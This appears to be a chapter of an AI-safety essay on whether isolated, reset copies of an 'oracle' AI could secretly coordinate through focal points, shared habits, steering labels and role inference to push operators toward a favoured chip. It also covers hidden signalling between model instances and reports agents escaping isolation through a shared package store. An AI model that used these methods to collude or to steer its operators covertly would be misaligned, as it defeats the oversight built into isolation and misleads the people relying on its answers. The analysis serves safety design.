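Resetting an oracle isolates its copies from one another, much as its operators are isolated. The cooling compound plan requires the laboratory's copy and the standards body's copy to name the same compound out of two hundred, and they will rarely match by choosing at random. To do better without communicating, the copies need a focal point, an option that each chooses because it expects the others to choose it.

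Operators can have focal points too. If companies want compatible equipment but don't talk to each other, each may choose what it expects the others to choose, and the wording of the oracle's answer can make one option stand out. Unlike focal points among copies, these depend on what stands out to people rather than to the oracle.

### Choosing the same number

The economist Thomas Schelling described focal points in 1960. In a standard example, two people who can't communicate each choose a whole number from 1 to 100, and they win a prize if they choose the same one. Random choices would match 1 percent of the time. People do much better because many of them choose 1, 50 or 100. Any match wins the same prize, but these three numbers stand out as the first, the middle and the last, and each player can expect the other to notice that.

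Researchers measure this with the coordination index, the probability that two people picked at random from a group made the same choice. If n people take part and m<sub>j</sub> of them choose option j, the index is

CI = Σ<sub>j</sub> m<sub>j</sub>(m<sub>j</sub> − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Suppose ten people play the number game, and six choose 50, three choose 1 and one chooses 100. The index is (6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0)/(10 × 9), or 0.4. To compare questions with different numbers of options, researchers multiply the index by the number of options. This normalised index is about 1 when people choose at random and equals the number of options when everyone agrees.

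Players who can't confer can sometimes do better by choosing an option that stands out, even if its reward is lower. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) describes a game in which two strangers each pick one of ten levers. Nine levers are labelled 1 and the tenth is labelled 0.9, and the players receive the labelled amount only if they pick the same lever. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) points out that players who can't confer have no good way to choose among the nine identical levers. If both pick one of the nine, they will match one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. Two players who both see this will pick the tenth lever and receive 0.9.

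The oracle's copies might likewise settle on a slightly worse compound because it is the only one of its kind, provided it is still good enough to recommend. Suppose each copy chooses that compound with probability 0.5 and otherwise chooses at random from the other 199. Two copies then match just over 25 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent if both chose at random from all 200. Such a focal point could partly replace the shared random draw that a reset takes away. But if the plan needed five copies to name the same compound, they would do so only about 3 percent of the time.

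Copies of one model can settle on the same plan more easily than strangers can, because they share habits as well as reasons. Faced with nine identical levers, two copies might both pick the leftmost one. This shared habit helps only if both see the levers in the same order.

### How well language models match

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 language models with people from an earlier study in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each city had 14 multiple-choice questions. In the "pick" task, participants simply chose an option. In "guess", they tried to name the option a partner would choose, and in "coordinate", both partners tried to choose the same one. The models answered each question 90 times, with the options in three different orders.

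The table gives the normalised index. The Llama column pools three models from Meta, and the Qwen column pools two from Alibaba.

| City and task | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
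| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models did as well as people or better on most of these measures. People's choices were close to random when they chose freely and became much more alike when they tried to match, whereas the models' choices were alike even when they had no reason to match. On a question with five options, the Llama score for "pick" in Nottingham means that two answers agree about 44 percent of the time. Giving the models a reason to match raised this only to 50 percent.

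Most of the models' agreement therefore seems to come from shared habits, which a reset does not remove. These habits also make steering harder to detect, because honest answers agree more often. If the oracle chose at random among four chips, five honest answers would all favour the same chip about 0.4 percent of the time. If it habitually chose one chip 60 percent of the time and split the rest evenly, they would do so about 8 percent of the time. Designers would need to measure the oracle's habits on questions where it has nothing to gain before treating agreement as suspicious.

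Models from one family coordinated better than a mixed group. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three families, the group did about as well as people in Amsterdam but clearly worse than people in Nottingham. They also write that people in Nottingham still did better on "guess" and "coordinate" when the models came from a single family, which seems to conflict with the Llama scores in the table. The evidence that models coordinate better within one family is stronger than the evidence for any ranking of models against people.

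The models did worst on questions where people relied on common sense or culture. When people tried to match a partner on a time of the week, they overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. Given four American states and Ontario, people favoured Florida, while the models tended to choose the first option listed. On a question about prizes, people chose money so often that two people would match about 87 percent of the time. The models most often chose chocolate and matched about 54 percent of the time. They matched slightly more often on that question when they weren't asked to coordinate.

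Sometimes an option stood out to the models for a reason few people would notice. When people had to guess which year a partner would choose from 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, most named 2000. Many models chose 1979, the only prime number in the list. Copies of an oracle might similarly choose the same option without it looking unusual to everyone checking their answers.

Aharon and colleagues ran two of OpenAI's open-weight models at low, medium and high reasoning settings, and found that the higher settings didn't clearly improve the score and sometimes lowered it. The larger model often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option in a shuffled list. When one version of the experiment asked for the choice most relevant to Nottingham's culture, the larger model chose 1978, reasoning that the local football club won the league that year.

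This counts against the argument, made earlier with two suspects and a café, that systems which reason better will reason more alike. The evidence is limited because both models are much weaker than the strongest systems of late 2026. But a longer chain of reasoning has more points where copies can diverge, and these games have no rule for when to stop reasoning.

The habit of choosing the first option would also do little to help the copies coordinate in the cooling compound case. It works when copies see the same list in the same order, but the copy drafting the energy test never sees the laboratory's list.

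### What stands out to people who never confer

Experiments show that labels can help people coordinate. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* explains that renaming the options doesn't change a game in standard theory, so experimenters can change only the names to see whether people choose differently. *Focal Points and Payoff Information* reports that labels are very effective focal points when every way of matching pays everyone the same. Labels are less reliable when the players would prefer to match on different options. They might help companies that only want compatible equipment, but would have less effect on rival chipmakers who each want their own product to win.

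People also distinguish between what they like and what they expect others to choose. On the question about prizes, two people who each picked one for themselves would match only about 29 percent of the time. According to Bardsley and Ule (2012), in *Focal Points Revisited*, team reasoning, in which each player asks what the group should do, can often explain coordination on focal points. To exploit this, an oracle would have to know whether its operators were trying to match one another or choosing what suited them.

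In an invented extension of the chip example, the laboratory, the insurer and the standards body each need a reference chip so that other organisations can compare results with theirs. Each receives an answer with the same five suitable chips. Every answer calls the favoured chip "the usual reference" and lists the other four as alternatives. Any two operators would match 20 percent of the time if they chose at random, and about 87 percent of the time if the label worked as well as money did among the prizes.

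To coordinate, each copy only has to attach the label to the chip it already prefers, so the same chip gets the label in every answer, even after a reset.

Isolating the operators does weaken this method, however. A label is a good meeting point only if people expect others to see it too, and an isolated operator sees it only in a private answer. The label might still work if operators know they all use the same oracle and assume it describes the chips the same way to everyone. Otherwise the oracle would have to rely on something already well known, such as which chip sells best, and the best seller might not be the chip it is steering operators toward. It could probably tip the choice among several already prominent chips more easily than it could make an obscure one stand out.

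The oracle also needs to predict what people find obvious. When Aharon and colleagues mixed human answers on the "coordinate" task with answers from the larger OpenAI model, the normalised index was 0.54 lower than for people alone in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham. But the researchers had told the model that its partner was another language model, so it had no reason to predict human answers. When they told it that its partner was a person from the city, the differences shrank to 0.09 and 0.49. On the question about times of the week, the same instruction led the models to choose Saturday night almost every time, which gave an index of 4.74 out of 5.

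Models may therefore be poor at choosing the same focal point as people by default, but considerably better when they try to, as a capable oracle would if it wanted its operators to converge.

### When one copy reads what another wrote

Shirnin and Kudelya (2026), in *For Your Eyes Only*, tested whether one instance of a model could pass a choice to another that shared none of its memory. The sender saw two words, learned which was the target, and wrote a description of each. The receiver read both descriptions and had to name the target.

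The experiment used 300 pairs of words and seven models. A third of the pairs were near-synonyms, such as "creator" and "maker", a third were abstract words and a third were concrete ones. Each pair came up twice, with the target switched, and the model scored only if the receiver was right both times, so a receiver could not score well just by always choosing the first description or a favourite word. Random guessing would succeed on 25 percent of pairs.

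When the sender could write anything, five of the seven models succeeded on more than 94 percent of pairs, and one made no mistakes. The other two scored about 80 and 69 percent. In many cases the sender simply stated which word was the target, which makes these results less remarkable. When the sender had to hide its signal from an uninformed reader, most models did much worse, although one remained highly reliable.

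Models from different families communicated less successfully than copies of the same model. In a smaller test with three models and 30 pairs, also under concealment, a sender and receiver from different families succeeded on 40 to 83 percent of pairs. Copies of one model succeeded on all 30, but only because Shirnin and Kudelya had chosen pairs that all three models had already solved with their own copies. The test therefore exaggerates the advantage of a shared model, though most combinations of different models still did much better than chance. The results support using an unrelated model to check an oracle's answers, but it isn't safe to assume that unrelated models can't communicate.

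The receiver in this game reads what the sender wrote, so information can pass one way between the copies. Twenty isolated operators and a perfect reset remove that channel, but it returns if a question quotes an earlier answer or if a later version of the oracle learns from text that includes one. The result is therefore relevant to cases where information gets past the separations, and is only weak evidence about copies that receive nothing from one another.

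The OpenAI agents that Wijk and colleagues studied were supposed to be isolated, but they found a way to communicate through a shared store of software packages. This is evidence that isolation can fail, but not that copies can coordinate without a channel.

### The same aim, the same plan and different parts

In both 2026 experiments, the researchers told the models a lot that a reset oracle would have to work out alone. In the matching tasks, they told each model that it had a partner, showed both models the same options and explained how they could both win. In the other experiment, they told each sender and receiver the rules of the game and its role. Shirnin and Kudelya warn that their results don't show that models would behave similarly in ordinary use, where nobody asks them to coordinate.

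Copies of a reset oracle would first need to share an aim. This is the easiest requirement for copies of one model to meet, because an aim learned in training is in every copy.

The copies would also need the same plan. Copies with the same aim and knowledge might reach it independently, especially if it is obvious. But many plans could help a chip, and each copy starts from a different question. A request about fire risk might lead one copy to a plan built on insurance costs, while a request about compounds leads another to a plan built on patents. Copies willing to make the sort of deal Armstrong feared between oracles would still have to settle on its terms.

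Each copy must then work out its own part. Copies that receive the same question and reason in the same way will tend to give the same answer, which helps if they all have to do the same thing. It can be a disadvantage if one copy has to recommend compound A and another compound B, because they will tend to recommend the same one.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested current models by having copies of the same model play about 53,000 games without communicating. In games where both players gained by acting alike, copies tended to converge on the same choice. In games that required different choices, they were more likely to duplicate each other than to split up, because they had no way to tell which should give way. Knowing that they were copies didn't solve this, and could lead both to use the same rule of thumb. Results from two-player games also did not predict results in larger teams well,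 and no model did consistently well in both, so success in pairs is weak evidence of what twenty copies could do.

*Theory of Scene* (2026) finds that language models of the same kind, acting at the same time and without communication, fail both to divide targets that only one of them should take and to agree on targets they should share. It calls this problem the "symmetry trap". Randomness in the models' answers doesn't solve the division problem, and trying to predict one another makes their choices diverge when they need to agree.

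Even if copies chose their parts perfectly at random, they would often leave some parts unfilled. If n copies each choose one of n parts at random, the chance that every part has exactly one copy is n!/n<sup>n</sup>. This is 50 percent for two copies, 22 percent for three, 4 percent for five and about one in 43 million for twenty.

Some plans allow several copies to take the same part. If a plan has five parts and each needs at least one copy, twenty copies choosing at random will fill all five about 94 percent of the time. Spare copies can therefore make up for the lack of assigned parts, but only if the copies spread out across the parts and the duplicated answers do no harm.

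### What a question can tell a copy about its part

Copies can divide their work more reliably if something in their questions tells them apart. Aharon and colleagues tested a game called the Bargaining Table that shows how. Two players have squares on a nine-by-nine board scattered with discs of different values. Without communicating, each player decides which of them should get each disc. If they agree, the chosen player receives the disc's value, and if they don't, both lose 20 percent of it.

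A player knows which square is its own, and giving each disc to the nearer player is an obvious way to divide them. The larger OpenAI model behaved much like a program written to follow that rule. When language models were matched with students' recorded choices, the two players together earned about 61 points over the games, compared with 51 for two people. Here too, a higher reasoning setting didn't improve the results, though the larger model did much better than the smaller one.

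In the chip example, a copy can often infer its role from its question. A copy asked to grade fire risk can tell that it is dealing with the insurance side of any plan. The copies in the cooling compound plan also have different roles already, since one lists compounds and the other drafts a test. But they have no way to agree on the compound, and neither can be sure that the other's question has been asked.

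Suppose two laboratories ask the same question, and a plan needs one to test compound A and the other compound B. The copies could use the laboratories' different names, assigning compound A to names starting with A to M and compound B to the rest. Even if both copies thought of this rule, it would fail whenever both names fell in the same half of the alphabet. With names split evenly between the halves, that would happen half the time, so the rule would do no better than tossing coins. Copies that knew both names could assign compound A to the laboratory whose name came first alphabetically.

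To coordinate, each copy therefore needs to know something about the others' distinguishing details as well as its own. The players at the Bargaining Table see the whole board, including the other player's square. *Theory of Scene* concludes that models coordinate better by reasoning from a scene they share than by predicting one another. Isolated copies of an oracle share much less. They know the same general facts about laboratories, insurers and chip markets from training, but each sees only one of the current questions.

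Operators can accidentally give the copies the missing context. If each laboratory mentions that it shares a research programme with the other and gives the other's name, each copy learns that there is a second laboratory and who it is. A laboratory could usually omit its partner's name with little loss, because the copy can recommend compounds without it.

The leaning answers avoid the problem of dividing parts altogether, because every copy has the same part, which is to favour the chip.
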